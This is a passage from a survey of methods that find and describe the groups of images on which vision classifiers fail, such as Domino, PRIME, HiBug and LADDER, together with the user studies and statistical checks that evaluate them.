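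The failures described by the AdaVision topics also occurred on images from another source. ViT-H/14 failed on 23.3% of matching images from Google Image Search, compared with 27.4% of a fresh set from LAION-5B. Gao and colleagues then trained ViT-H/14 further on 600 images that matched the topics, and its failure rate on other matching images fell to 9.4% for Google and 8.8% for LAION-5B. Training on 600 generic images of the same classes reduced the rates only to about 17%. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%, and accuracy on the control topics did not fall.

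### People describe slices

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people can look at a slice and correctly say where the model fails. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to recognise objects in COCO's everyday photographs, and planted no errors. For each of five classes (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four slices from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot, which clusters a two-dimensional map of the model's own embedding. For comparison, they also drew four random sets of the model's errors per class, making 60 slices in all.

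The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without being told which method had produced them, and three people saw each slice. For each slice, participants looked at its 20 most typical images, with the errors outlined in red, and individually wrote a description of one group on which the model seemed to do badly. They then selected the images that fitted their description and rated how hard it had been to write. This produced 180 descriptions.

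To test a description, the researchers ranked the images of that class by CLIP similarity to its wording, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They wrote rules for what counted as a match and checked them against the participant's selections. For "people feeding a giraffe", for example, an image had to include a person and some food. The people who applied the rules did not know which method had produced the slice or which images the model got wrong. The researchers then compared the model's accuracy on the matching images with its accuracy on the 100 images nearest to "a photo of" plus the class name. They counted a description as correct if the gap was more than 20 points.

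For 44 of the descriptions they could not find 15 matching images, which left 136 to test. Of these, 51% were correct.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's lead over random errors could easily be due to chance, and the gap between Domino and PlaneSpot narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Domino ranked first, PlaneSpot second and random errors third at every threshold up to 50 points.

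A random sample of errors contains a larger share of images from hard groups than a random sample of all images does, which may explain why the rate for random errors is as high as 35%. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a class, and the model recognises 50% of it and 80% of everything else. The group then accounts for 22% of the errors, or about four images in a set of 20. An observant person could notice them and describe the group, and the description would be correct, because the model's accuracy on the group is 27 points below its 77% accuracy on the whole class.

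### Coherence and correctness

Many earlier evaluations counted a slice as a success if people could find a description that fitted most of its images. Domino and PlaneSpot did about equally well by that standard. On average, participants matched 12.9 of Domino's 20 images and 12.8 of PlaneSpot's to their own descriptions, compared with 8.8 for random errors. They also found slices from both methods easier to describe than random errors.

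Among the slices from the two methods, the number of matching images did not predict whether a description was correct (the correlation was 0.06). Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices. The selection effect would produce this result, because a method can fill a slice with errors from one recognisable group whether the model fails on most of that group or very little of it.

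With about 85 descriptions, the study is too small to rule out a weak link. The true correlation could be as high as roughly 0.27, but even then coherence would be a poor substitute for testing the description. Yu and colleagues require a slice to be as coherent as possible "for convenience of interpretation". This is reasonable because coherent slices are easier to describe, but a high compactness score doesn't show that the description is true.

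### Three readers, three descriptions

Readers often disagreed about what a slice showed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the 40 slices, all three descriptions were different.

Even the 25% is generous, because the researchers counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators judged that they meant the same thing. By that rule, 48 of 120 pairs were equivalent. Only 26 would have counted if both annotators had to agree.

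Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which required a single group. In a pilot study without that rule, people often named two groups, such as giraffes in silhouette and giraffes next to a striped animal. If a slice mixes two groups, as PlaneSpot's often did in the tests with planted failures, two readers can describe different groups and both be right. *HiBug2* cites the disagreement as one reason error slices have no agreed right answer to score against. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the disagreement could also be useful, because a team could collect several descriptions of a slice and test them all.

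### How firm the percentages are

The share of correct descriptions depends heavily on how the researchers find matching images and what they compare them with. Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis in two other ways. The first kept the same matching images but compared them with every image of the class. This baseline is harder to fall below because the model does worse on the whole class than on the clear views that CLIP ranks highest. The second also changed the search, ranking images by how much better they fitted the description than the plain class name, so that a search for giraffes with zebras would not just return very typical giraffes.

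| | Main analysis | Whole class as baseline | Whole class and new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All descriptions | 51% | 37% | 68% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

Domino comes first and random errors last in every column, and the difference between them is always significant. The percentages are much less certain. In a trial with five descriptions, 75% of the images from the new search matched the description, compared with 48% from the original search. But the new search also found harder examples. The model recognised 30% of its matching images, compared with 47% of those from the original search. Neither search returns a random sample of the described population, so neither measures the true gap.

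Small samples add more uncertainty. Suppose the model recognises 85% of a class and 75% of the images that fit a description. The true gap is 10 points, so the description should fail, but with 15 matching images it would pass about one time in five. The 44 untested descriptions also leave the evidence incomplete, but they can't explain Domino's lead. Even if all of them were wrong, about 52% of Domino's descriptions would still be correct, compared with 30% for random errors.

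The matching images came from the same COCO test set that the methods had searched, so some of the 20 displayed images may have been counted again in the test. That would make the descriptions look more accurate than they are. The significance tests also treat the descriptions as independent observations, although three came from each slice and 12 from each person. The study used only one small classifier, one set of everyday photographs and 15 students. Johnson and colleagues note that experts such as doctors may interpret slices differently in their own field.

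### Why the two verdicts on Domino differ

In one study, Domino's slices led to correct descriptions 73% of the time. In the other, they led to captions with failure rates close to those of the baselines. Both results can be true because the studies differ in many ways.

The most obvious difference between the two studies is the model. Johnson and colleagues' classifier missed between 17% and 42% of the objects in each class, so Domino had many errors to group. ViT-H/14 made only a few errors per class, and no description is correct for a cluster of two or three unrelated mistakes.

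Another difference is that people wrote the descriptions in one study and software wrote them in the other. A person looking at 20 images can ignore the ones that don't fit and wouldn't write "skiing at sandal". The 73% success rate therefore reflects both Domino's clusters and the people who described them. Neither study gave people and captioning software the same slices, so the results can't show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

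The two studies also took their new images from different sources. COCO's test images resemble those in which Domino found its slices, whereas LAION-5B contains drawings, advertisements and many other kinds of images that ImageNet lacks. A pattern found in 50 ImageNet photographs may therefore not hold in images from the web.

The two studies also report different quantities, one a share of correct descriptions and the other an average failure rate, but they can be compared roughly. To pass the 20-point test against the generic prompt, a caption for ViT-H/14 would need a failure rate above 21.3%. With an average of 8.6%, at most 40% of the captions can exceed that rate, and the limit for the OFA captions is 34%. For ResNet-50, the limits are 57% and 71%. These are upper limits on the captions that made sense, and the real shares may be far lower, but they suggest that the two studies conflict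 less on the weaker classifier. Domino's record with human readers is good evidence for models that still make many mistakes, but the AdaVision comparison gives reason to doubt that it extends to more accurate models.

### Later studies with users

Participants in Johnson and colleagues' study asked to see more than the 20 images, and one wanted to retrieve others to check "how good my label (hypothesis) was". Several later tools let users retrieve more images, but user studies of these tools have mostly examined how people work with them, so they neither confirm nor revise the 2023 figures.

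*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for object detectors, built partly in response to the finding that people interpret slices inconsistently. The system clusters the detector's errors, then adds nearby correct detections to each cluster before calculating the detector's performance on that cluster. This reduces the selection effect, but the system adds detections because their embeddings are close, whether or not they fit the cluster's description. Language models write an explanation for each slice, and users can also type their own description to see how the detector performs on matching images. Yan, Xuan and colleagues evaluated the system with an expert study and three worked cases.

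In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) watched 13 experienced data scientists explore subgroups in tabular data while thinking aloud. The participants often used a feature that let them edit a subgroup's definition and see how each condition contributed to its unusual result. They found patterns that surprised them, but the study does not report how many would hold on new data. In interviews before the study, experts had told the researchers that they found it hard to tell whether differences between subgroups were real.

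*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) checks people's beliefs about a model's weaknesses against a known answer. The researchers weakened a model that predicts demand for bicycles by removing some of its training data. Participants choose which of six ranges of a feature contains a large error, and the right answer is the range where the weakened model differs most from one trained on all the data. They only have to recognise a weakness among six options, which is easier than describing one from a set of images.

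### Collecting every example that fits

A more complete test would label every example as fitting the description or not, then measure the model's accuracy on all those that fit. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, define a correct description this way and let the user set the margin. Their methods select sentences from a fixed list, so the researchers can work out in advance which ones are correct. They score each method on the share of its sentences that are correct and, separately, on how many images in each cluster the sentences fit. Because the second score, which measures something close to coherence, is kept separate, a method can't score well on correctness by returning a coherent set of errors.

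A fixed list doesn't help a user who has a new idea. Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer to collect the examples that fit any criterion a user writes, a task they call semantic data slicing. In their example, a classifier of toxic comments seems to make too many mistakes on texts about Muslims. A keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that refer to Saudi Arabia or Turkey instead.

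SemSlicer turns the criterion into a question, such as "Is the text related to muslim?" A language model or a person can refine the wording. The system then picks eight varied texts from the data, and a strong language model (GPT-4 in these experiments) answers the question for each. These serve as examples for a smaller, cheaper model, which labels every text in the data set "yes" or "no". The texts labelled "yes" form the slice. The labelling model is not given information about whether the classifier got a text right, so it cannot select for errors directly.

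Yang and colleagues tested the system on 26 slices with known members, in four collections of comments and reviews. They scored the results with F1, which is high only if most of the texts the system puts in a slice belong there and it finds most of the texts that belong. The average F1 was 71.6% for the best automatic version and 75.9% when a person helped write the question. Labelling 6,000 texts took about 15 minutes and cost $1.69, compared with an estimated $432 for crowd workers.

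SemSlicer's labels were often good enough to find weak groups. According to the true labels, the classifiers did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 slices. Tests on SemSlicer's versions of the slices identified all seven and raised one false alarm, for hateful comments about gay people. The researchers tested each slice at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests, so chance alone would produce about one false alarm.

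Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller, because they mix in texts from outside the group. On comments that mentioned Black people, the toxicity classifier's accuracy was 75.0% with the reference labels and 79.0% with SemSlicer's, compared with 93.5% overall. For comments about homosexuality, the gap shrank from 10.7 points to 5.7. It was still statistically significant, but it would no longer have met a rule that required a gap of 10 points. Some of SemSlicer's apparent errors may be errors in the reference labels. When Yang and colleagues inspected 40 texts that SemSlicer had supposedly included by mistake, they judged that 24 did belong.

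The criteria in these tests were simple, such as "price" or "Christian". Descriptions of slices can be longer and vaguer. For example, Johnson and colleagues mention "far away from the camera", which doesn't specify how far. *GH-ESD* scores how strongly each object fits a description instead of setting a cutoff, and looks for descriptions where the error rate rises steadily with the score.

A user may also find that their wording does not express what they meant. Yang and colleagues gave SemSlicer to a researcher who was studying how well language models' judgements of social behaviour match those of different groups of people. The first slice, for "gender", contained many texts that just used words like "he" or "she". After reading them, the researcher realised that the interesting cases involved an imbalance of power between men and women, and suggested that criterion instead. The new slices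 took seven minutes to produce, and the researcher agreed that most of the texts belonged in them.

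## Starting from words: searches over tags and attributes, 2023 to 2025

SemSlicer can collect every example that fits a description, but a user has to supply the description. A year earlier, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues had introduced *PRIME*, which searches for descriptions automatically. It labels every image with words, then looks for combinations of words that pick out images on which a classifier does badly. Domino works in the opposite order, grouping the images first and then finding words for the groups.

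The words, called tags, come from the Recognize Anything Model, a network that learned from captioned images to list the objects, colours and actions in a picture. A photograph of a fox might get the tags "orange", "grass", "trees" and "walking". The tagger has no access to the classifier's predictions, so the images with a given tag include ones the classifier got right. PRIME therefore avoids the selection effect that makes some false descriptions look true.

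PRIME handles each class separately, because a tag such as "water" can make waterbirds easier to recognise and landbirds harder. It discards rare tags, which leaves about 100 per class, and tests every combination of up to four. A combination counts as a failure mode if it meets three conditions:

1. Enough images in the class have all the tags (at least 30 in one experiment).
2. The classifier's accuracy on those images is well below its accuracy on the class (by at least 30 points in the same experiment).
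3. No tag is redundant. Dropping any one of them must give a group on which accuracy is higher, by at least 10 points for a pair of tags, 5 for three tags and 2.5 for four.

One classifier recognised 86.23% of the apes in Living17, a set of 88,400 animal photographs in 17 classes. Its accuracy fell to 41.88% when the tags "black", "hang" and "branch" occurred together. Results on images outside the search were similar:

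| Tags | Accuracy on unseen images |
|---|---|
| hang, branch, black | 41.18% |
| hang, branch | 56.33% |
| hang, black | 56.25% |
| branch, black | 54.67% |
| hang | 70.09% |
| branch | 69.23% |
| black | 73.21% |

Dropping any one of the three tags raises accuracy by at least 13 points, so all three belong in the description. A method that reported only single words would have found a much milder problem.

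### Distance and shared attributes

Rezaei and colleagues started from words because they doubted that images close together in an embedding share attributes that people would name. To test this, they measured distances in CLIP's embedding between images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labeled for 40 attributes.

| Attributes in common | Average distance | Chance of being farther apart than two random faces |
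|---|---|---|
| Any number | 9.49 | 50% |
| At least 3 | 9.23 | 42% |
| At least 5 | 8.89 | 34% |
| At least 7 | 8.32 | 25% |

They also took random portraits and looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each. On average, only 2.9 attributes were present in at least 80% of the neighbours. Yet the collection contained 50 other portraits that shared about 7.6 attributes with the original. The gap was larger for a set of bird photographs with 312 attributes, where the two figures were 1.5 and 12.3.

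A cluster in CLIP's space will therefore usually contain images that lack a given attribute and leave out many that have it, so it is hard to find a caption that fits the whole cluster. The distances still carry some information, since faces with more in common tend to be closer. But two faces that share five attributes may differ in twenty others, and a good embedding should reflect those differences too.

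On Living17, Domino's captions included "a photo of the titanic sinking" for a group of foxes and "a photo of the bullet wound" for a group of salamanders. PRIME can't produce phrases like these, because its descriptions contain only the class name and tags that the images share.

### Chance finds and tagging mistakes

With 100 tags, each class has about 4.1 million possible combinations of one to four tags. PRIME searched all 17 classes of Living17 in under five minutes, partly because it skips combinations that few images have. It found 132 failure modes, of which 36 had one tag, 68 had two, 24 had three and 4 had four.

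Unlike Slice Finder, PRIME does not correct for testing many slices. Its main protection against chance findings is the large drop in accuracy it requires. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy on apes were 86.23% for every combination of tags. A group of 30 images would fall 30 points short by chance about 14 times in a million. If all 4.1 million combinations had exactly 30 images, about 60 would look like failure modes. The real number of chance findings should be much lower, because most combinations are too rare to qualify and accuracy varies less in larger groups.

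Images not used in the search provide a better check, because a failure mode found by chance is unlikely to recur on them. About 86% of the failure modes found in Living17 still had a drop of at least 25 points on unseen images. For a classifier of young and old faces in CelebA, 79% still had a drop of at least 20 points.

These thresholds are lower than the 30-point drop that the search required, so they allow for some shrinkage. On Living17, failure modes with three tags had an average drop of 26.8 points on unseen images, which is below the minimum for selection. A search that picks the worst groups out of millions tends to overstate how bad they are. Most of the drops were still large enough to pass the 20-point test that Johnson and colleagues applied to people's descriptions.

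But PRIME's test is easier to pass, because the same tagger decides which images belong to a group in both sets. Testing on unseen images therefore guards against chance, but not against a mistake the tagger makes consistently. For example, if the tagger wrongly attached "hang" to blurry photographs of apes, the classifier would do badly on "hang" in both sets, and the failure mode would pass the test with a wrong description.

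Rezaei and colleagues checked the tagger by hand on 100 photographs of butterflies. About 87% of the tags it assigned were right, and it assigned about 82% of the tags that applied. If its mistakes on different tags were independent, only about 66% of the images given three particular tags would fit all three, and the tagger would assign all three to about 55% of the images that fit them. The group of images that PRIME measures can therefore differ a good deal from the group the tags describe.

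A correct tag can also mislead a reader. In pictures of foxes in a zoo, the tag "white" may refer to the fox or to something else. Rezaei and colleagues therefore leave their descriptions as lists of tags instead of turning them into sentences.

One test did not depend on the tagger. ChatGPT turned tags into captions such as "a photo of a black ape on a tree branch", and an image generator produced 50 pictures for each caption. On average, the classifier did worse on pictures generated from failure modes than on pictures generated from groups where it had made no mistakes. This supports the tag descriptions, but the gap would be smaller if the failure modes were compared with the whole class instead of the easiest groups.

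### HiBug

PRIME uses whatever tags a general-purpose tagger returns. *HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) instead uses a language model to choose attributes for the task. To test a classifier that detects lipstick, for example, a user asks ChatGPT for attributes that describe a person's appearance and gets answers such as gender, age and hair colour. BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, supplies possible values for each attribute from a sample of images, then assigns every image one value per attribute.

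HiBug checks the classifier's accuracy for each value separately and for each full combination of values. In one of its slices, the classifier was 60% accurate on young white men with brown hair, a pensive expression, no beard and no makeup. HiBug has no equivalent of PRIME's third condition, so a reader can't tell from this slice which of the seven details matter.

Chen and colleagues tested HiBug on part of Domino's benchmark. In 457 settings with a strong planted correlation, HiBug gave the exact name of the planted feature or a synonym 72.6% of the time. This rises to 84.9% if a different value of the same attribute also counts, such as "female" when the planted feature was "male". For 99 rare slices, HiBug found the name 66.6% of the time, or 80.8% if narrower terms such as "latte" for "coffee" count.

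Domino's top phrase was right for 41% of correlation slices and 35% of rare slices, but the comparison favours HiBug because HiBug's test doesn't penalise wrong answers reported alongside the right one and leaves out the weaker correlations. The planted features also came from existing annotations, many of which ChatGPT is likely to list.

Chen and colleagues then selected slices on which the model had been at least 20 points less accurate than overall. To check these slices, they measured the model's accuracy on new images from outside the validation set that had the same attribute values.

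| Task | All new images | New images in the selected slices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting lipstick | 90.7% | 80.4% | 10.3 points |
| Recognising retail products | 77.8% | 53.9% | 23.9 points |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 87.3% | 77.4% | 9.9 points |

The model did worse on the selected slices in all three tasks, so HiBug was finding real weaknesses. In two of the tasks, however, the average gap was only about half the minimum required to select a slice, probably because the slices were small. In one timing run, 20,000 images fell into up to 4,536 combinations, so many slices must have contained only a few images.

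### HiBug2

Chen, Zhao and Xu first circulated *HiBug2* under the name DebugAgent. It chooses attributes more carefully than HiBug and searches their combinations faster. HiBug's attributes mostly concerned the main object, and their values could overlap, as when "age" included "young", "teens" and "12". HiBug2 prompts GPT for attributes of the object, the background and the whole image. It also has GPT describe how pairs of images differ and name attributes that could make one class resemble another. One attribute for bears was whether a man-made object was present, which mattered because BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture included a zoo fence.

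The search starts with single attributes and adds one at a time. Like SliceLine, it drops slices that are too small (here, fewer than ten images) and skips every narrower slice within them.

For slices defined by three attributes, HiBug2's search was about 115 times as fast as checking every combination, and for four attributes it was 510 times as fast. After the search, HiBug2 removes any slice on which the model does better than on a broader slice that contains it. Tagging takes up most of the running time, at around 30 minutes for 10,000 images with 50 queries running at once.

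In a test on five kinds of bear, HiBug2 reported 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. Each slice combined three attributes, and the model's accuracy on it was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy. There were only about 4,250 validation images, so the 1,086 slices must overlap heavily.

Some of these slices probably also arose by chance. ResNet18 was 71.2% accurate on the bear images. Even if that were its true accuracy on every slice, a slice of ten images would score at least 20 points below it about 13% of the time.

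Chen, Zhao and Xu argue that a few wrong tags hardly affect the average performance of a slice. That holds for large slices, but two wrongly tagged images in a slice of ten can change its accuracy by up to 20 points.

The strongest evidence for HiBug2's descriptions comes from slices that it predicted instead of finding in the validation data. One method replaced a tag in a known error slice with the most similar tag for the same attribute. The other asked GPT to suggest difficult combinations without any information about the model. Both produced descriptions on which the models did worse than usual:

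| Source of the predicted slices | Image classification | Pose estimation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a tag | −7.6% | −34.5% | −64.6% |
| Asking GPT | −18.4% | −27.2% | −18.0% |

GPT's suggestions worked without any knowledge of the model's errors, which implies that some conditions are hard for models in general. As further evidence, the worst 10% of slices overlapped between models by an average of 86% for object detection and 73% for pose estimation, though only 31% for classification.

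The repair results are weaker evidence. Adding 500 training images from ResNet18's worst slices raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, but adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%, so more than half the gain would have come from extra data of any kind. Using HiBug's slices raised accuracy to 83.2%.

### Scoring sentences from a fixed list

These experiments on real errors don't measure how many correct descriptions a method misses. Csurka and colleagues can measure this because they know which sentences in their fixed list are correct. They call the task of describing errors in words Language-Based Error Explainability. In their tests, the margin for a correct sentence was a fifth of the standard deviation of performance across images. Their methods use the model's confidence to split the images into hard and easy ones, cluster each set separately and keep three sentences for each hard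 cluster. The simplest, TopS, keeps the sentences nearest to the hard cluster in an embedding like CLIP's. SetDiff first removes sentences that also fit the nearest easy cluster. Four metrics score the results:

- The hardness ratio is the share of a cluster's sentences that are correct.
- The coverage ratio is the average share of the cluster's images that each sentence fits.
- The true positive rate is the share of all correct sentences in the list that the method returns.
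- The Jaccard index is the number of correct sentences returned, divided by the number of sentences that are correct, returned or both.

If a method returns 30 sentences, and 10 of them are on a list of 20 correct sentences, its true positive rate is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. Its Jaccard index is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

The researchers mainly tested a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. It was trained on images of European cities in daylight and clear weather, and they ran it on three harder image datasets. They also tested ImageNet classifiers, one class at a time. The table gives the ImageNet results for ResNet-50.

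| Images | Method | Coverage ratio | Hardness ratio | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads in India | TopS | 72% | 2% | 4% |
| Roads in India | SetDiff | 28% | 38% | 44% |
| Roads in varied difficult conditions | TopS | 83% | 40% | 34% |
| Roads in varied difficult conditions | SetDiff | 55% | 62% | 45% |
| Roads at night or in fog, rain or snow | TopS | 92% | 44% | 20% |
| Roads at night or in fog, rain or snow | SetDiff | 25% | 24% | 40% |
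| ImageNet | TopS | 41% | 24% | 20% |
| ImageNet | SetDiff | 31% | 13% | 15% |

On the Indian roads, the sentences from TopS fitted 72% of the images in a cluster on average, but only 2% of the sentences were correct. Johnson and colleagues had found the same gap between coherence and correctness in people's descriptions. In the collection with fog and night scenes, for example, "foggy weather" accurately described some hard clusters, but fog, unlike night, did not lower the model's performance enough to count as a failure.

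No method did well on ImageNet, where at most 24% of the sentences were correct. Csurka and colleagues note that some clusters there were hard even for a person to describe beyond naming the class, though they don't report how many. This is direct evidence that some groups of natural errors have no obvious description.

The scores depend on knowing which images fit which sentence. For most of the data, the researchers accepted a match only when two question-answering models both output "yes". Compared with human labels on one collection, this rule missed 62% of the true matches and accepted 9.5% of the false ones. At those rates, about 70% of the accepted matches would be wrong for a sentence that fits a tenth of the images. Some sentences may therefore count as correct or incorrect by mistake.

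### How many errors the descriptions cover

The coverage ratio measures how well a sentence fits one cluster, not how many of the model's errors the descriptions account for. None of these four studies reports what share of all errors falls inside the described groups. When HiBug selects new training data, it adds slices until they contain 90% of the failures, but that 90% is a preset target rather than a measured result. HiBug's slices divide up the whole data set, so it can reach any share by including slices with milder problems.

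For a single group, the share follows from its size and error rate:

share of errors = share of images × error rate in the group ÷ overall error rate

The classifier misclassified 58% of the photographs of black apes hanging from branches, compared with 14% of all ape photographs, so this group contains about 4.2 times as many errors as its size would suggest. It would contain 21% of the errors if it made up 5% of the ape photographs, and about 2.4% if it had the minimum 30 images in a class of average size.

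Two earlier studies of vision models did publish enough to calculate this share. Singla and colleagues' group, purses without a buckle, contained 64% of the errors, and Jain and colleagues' group, front-to-back X-rays, contained 55%.

Even these figures overstate how much the descriptions explain, because the models would have made some errors in each group anyway. In both cases, the error rate inside the group was about twice the rate outside it, so about half the group's errors would have remained if the rates had been equal. The excess errors are 32% of all errors for purses and 27% for X-rays, which leaves most of the errors unexplained.

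### Failures without a tag

A search that starts from words can only return groups that have a description. PRIME drops any tag that appears in fewer than 50 images, about 1% of an average class in Living17, so it may miss rare problems. Like Bias-to-Text, it may also work less well on medical images, because its tagger was trained on ordinary pictures. Rezaei and colleagues expect specialised taggers to solve this.

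HiBug has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may not suggest any useful attributes for an uncommon task, and that HiBug may miss bugs tied to attributes ChatGPT leaves out. Users can add attributes themselves, but only ones they already suspect are linked to bugs.

Csurka and colleagues showed how much the choice of words matters by trying different lists of sentences on the same road images. With 74 sentences, nearly all about objects, only five were correct: those about tunnels, bridges, traffic lights, buses and snow. With a second list of 148 sentences, which also covered lighting and image quality, "taken at night" and "with motion blur" were correct too. The model failed at night in both cases, but a search with the first list could not have found this.

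If a tag search finds nothing, the model may therefore have no large weak spots, or its weak spots may lie outside the vocabulary. Clustering doesn't have this limitation, since it can return a group that nobody has a name for, such as the vine snakes and analogue clocks that InfEmbed found. A team could combine the two approaches by clustering the errors that no tag combination accounts for.

The descriptions also come from outside the model under test, and *CB-SLICE* warns that such explanations may not identify the true source of the errors. Lists of tags capture relationships poorly. The tags "person", "giraffe" and "food" fit both a picture of someone feeding a giraffe and one of someone eating lunch near a giraffe. *SliceLens* (2025) therefore tests whole sentences, and it introduces a benchmark, FeSD, in which experts marked the true slices.

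## Language models that propose and test explanations of errors, 2024 to 2026

Sentences can express relationships that lists of tags miss. In 2024, researchers began using a language model to write each candidate explanation as a sentence, called a hypothesis, and testing it against data in a separate step. Language models can write a plausible explanation for almost anything, so these methods depend on their tests to reject false hypotheses.

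### LADDER

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, describe a method of this kind for image classifiers. It works on one class at a time and begins by looking for text about whatever the misclassified images lack. LADDER trains a small network that converts the tested classifier's embeddings into those of a model like CLIP. It then takes the difference between two averages:

difference = average of correctly classified images − average of misclassified images

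It retrieves the sentences in a large text collection that have the highest dot product with this difference, taking 200 for photographs and 100 for medical images.

In a simplified example, each embedding has one number for how much an X-ray resembles a collapsed lung and one for how much it resembles a chest drain. Suppose the average is (0.8, 0.6) for the collapsed lungs that the classifier caught and (0.7, 0.1) for those it missed. Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.1, 0.5). A sentence about a drain, at (0.2, 0.98), scores 0.51, while a sentence about a large collapsed lung, at (1, 0), scores 0.10.

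GPT-4o then reads the retrieved sentences, without seeing any images, and lists attributes that the classifier may depend on. For each attribute, it also writes several test sentences that describe the attribute in different settings. LADDER averages the embeddings of these test sentences and scores every image in the class:

score = converted embedding of the image · average embedding of the test sentences

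LADDER treats images that score below a threshold as lacking the attribute. These images become an error slice if the classifier's error rate on them is at least 10% above its error rate on the whole class. LADDER therefore describes the slice by what its images lack, as in "collapsed lungs without a chest tube".

To repair the classifier, LADDER uses the scores to label each image as having or lacking the attribute, builds a balanced set from those labels and retrains only the classifier's last layer. It does this once per hypothesis and classifies each new image with the version whose hypothesis has the highest score.

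Captions can describe how objects are arranged, which a list of tags leaves out. In an artificial test, Ghosh and colleagues pasted a yellow box and a red box onto photographs of birds. The yellow box was to the left of the red one in 95% of the training images of one class, and the positions were random in the other class. The classifier learned to rely on the arrangement. A tagger would list both boxes in every image, but GPT-4o read captions that mentioned their positions, and its first hypothesis was the boxes' relative position. It also proposed small birds, overlapping boxes and birds on branches, none of which the researchers had planted.

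### Results with and without reports

The text can describe images other than those under test. CXR-14, the X-ray collection from the chest-drain example, has no reports, so the researchers took sentences from MIMIC-CXR, a separate collection. The retrieved sentences repeatedly mentioned chest tubes, and GPT-4o proposed the tubes and the size of the lung collapse as causes of the errors.

The embedding model affects what LADDER retrieves. With a version of CXR-CLIP (a CLIP-like model for X-rays) trained on CXR-14 and two other collections, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes 268 times, compared with 114 times with a version not trained on CXR-14. Both versions led to the right hypothesis.

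Photographs usually come without text, so Ghosh and colleagues used a captioning model to write some. They also tried a version without captions, using models such as LLaVA, which can answer questions about a picture. They warn that LADDER may miss subtle errors if the text lacks the right technical terms, and that it can't be used in fields that have no model linking images to text.

In the scores reported in an earlier version of the paper, LADDER had an advantage only on medical images. Its precision-at-10 was 0.9 for collapsed lungs without a tube, compared with 0.6 for both Domino and FACTS. For breast cancers without calcifications (calcium deposits visible on a mammogram), it was 0.6 against 0.4. The three methods were nearly equal on photographs of birds, faces and pets.

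The repairs improved accuracy on the worst group in all five image datasets below. The last column gives the best result from the other repair methods the researchers tried, many of which need labels for the hidden groups.

| Images | Worst group | Before repair | LADDER | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Birds on the unusual background | 69.1% | 91.4% | 88.7% |
| Celebrity portraits | Blond men | 62.2% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
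| CXR-14 | Collapsed lungs without a tube | 60.3% | 76.2% | 71.3% |
| RSNA mammograms | Cancers without calcifications | 69.8% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| VinDr mammograms | Abnormalities without calcifications | 45.6% | 82.5% | 68.1% |

Overall AUC on the X-rays hardly changed, from 0.874 before the repair to 0.868 after. Running the language models for all the experiments cost about $28. Four models proposed somewhat different attributes, but all identified the chest tube as one.

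LADDER can also use records that accompany an image. It drew on patient data and image file headers to propose age, the angle of the X-ray, breast implants and the way the file encodes brightness as possible explanations for errors. A captioning model might never mention the brightness encoding.

### What LADDER's test measures

The repair results rely on true group labels, but LADDER tests its hypotheses using scores computed from the embedding of the classifier it is testing. That embedding also reflects how strongly the classifier detects the disease. If the classifier barely detects a faint collapsed lung, the image may get a low score for "collapsed lung with a chest tube" even when a tube is visible. The low-scoring group would then have a high error rate partly because low scores pick out images that are hard for the classifier to classify.

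Some of the published figures for LADDER seem to overstate the classifier's failure. On collapsed lungs, the classifier was 97.7% accurate on the images that LADDER scored as having a tube and 48.1% accurate on the rest. According to the drain labels, its accuracy on lungs without a tube was 60.3%. The 48.1% and 60.3% figures may come from different parts of the data, but LADDER's way of scoring images would produce this kind of overstatement.

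The results for photographs of stethoscopes are harder to believe. Accuracy was 44 points lower on images that LADDER scored as lacking the Littmann brand, 42 points lower on those without a medical setting and 35 points lower on those without children playing with the stethoscope. Children playing with the stethoscope are unlikely to affect accuracy almost as much as a medical setting does. A simpler explanation is that all three of LADDER's scores rise when the stethoscope is easy for the classifier to recognise.

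For photographs of ants, some of the listed attributes would fail a 10-point margin. The classifier was 67.5% accurate on ants without green leaves and 69.8% accurate on ants with a yellow flower. The other half of each split gives the opposite bound, so accuracy on the whole class must lie between 67.5% and 69.8%. Of the five listed attributes, only the lack of a textured surface, at 59.6%, could be 10 points below the class accuracy.

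Ghosh and colleagues also ran significance tests, which gave extremely low p-values for every data set. But each test measured accuracy on 100 randomly drawn images, repeated this 1,000 times and treated the repetitions as independent evidence, although redrawing from the same images adds no new information. With this procedure, a difference between 90% and 88% accuracy would give a *t* of about 14, even if it had arisen by chance in the original data. The tests therefore can't distinguish real weaknesses from chance differences in the sample.

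### From images to objects

LADDER marks each image as right or wrong. An object detector has to find every car or person in an image and draw a box around each, so it can get some right and others wrong in the same image. If one error marks the whole image as a failure, the detector looks worse on crowded images than it is. A detector that misses 3% of cars, regardless of the surroundings, will miss at least one car in 26% of images with ten cars. A search over whole images could therefore report "busy streets" as an error slice even though the detector finds cars equally well everywhere.

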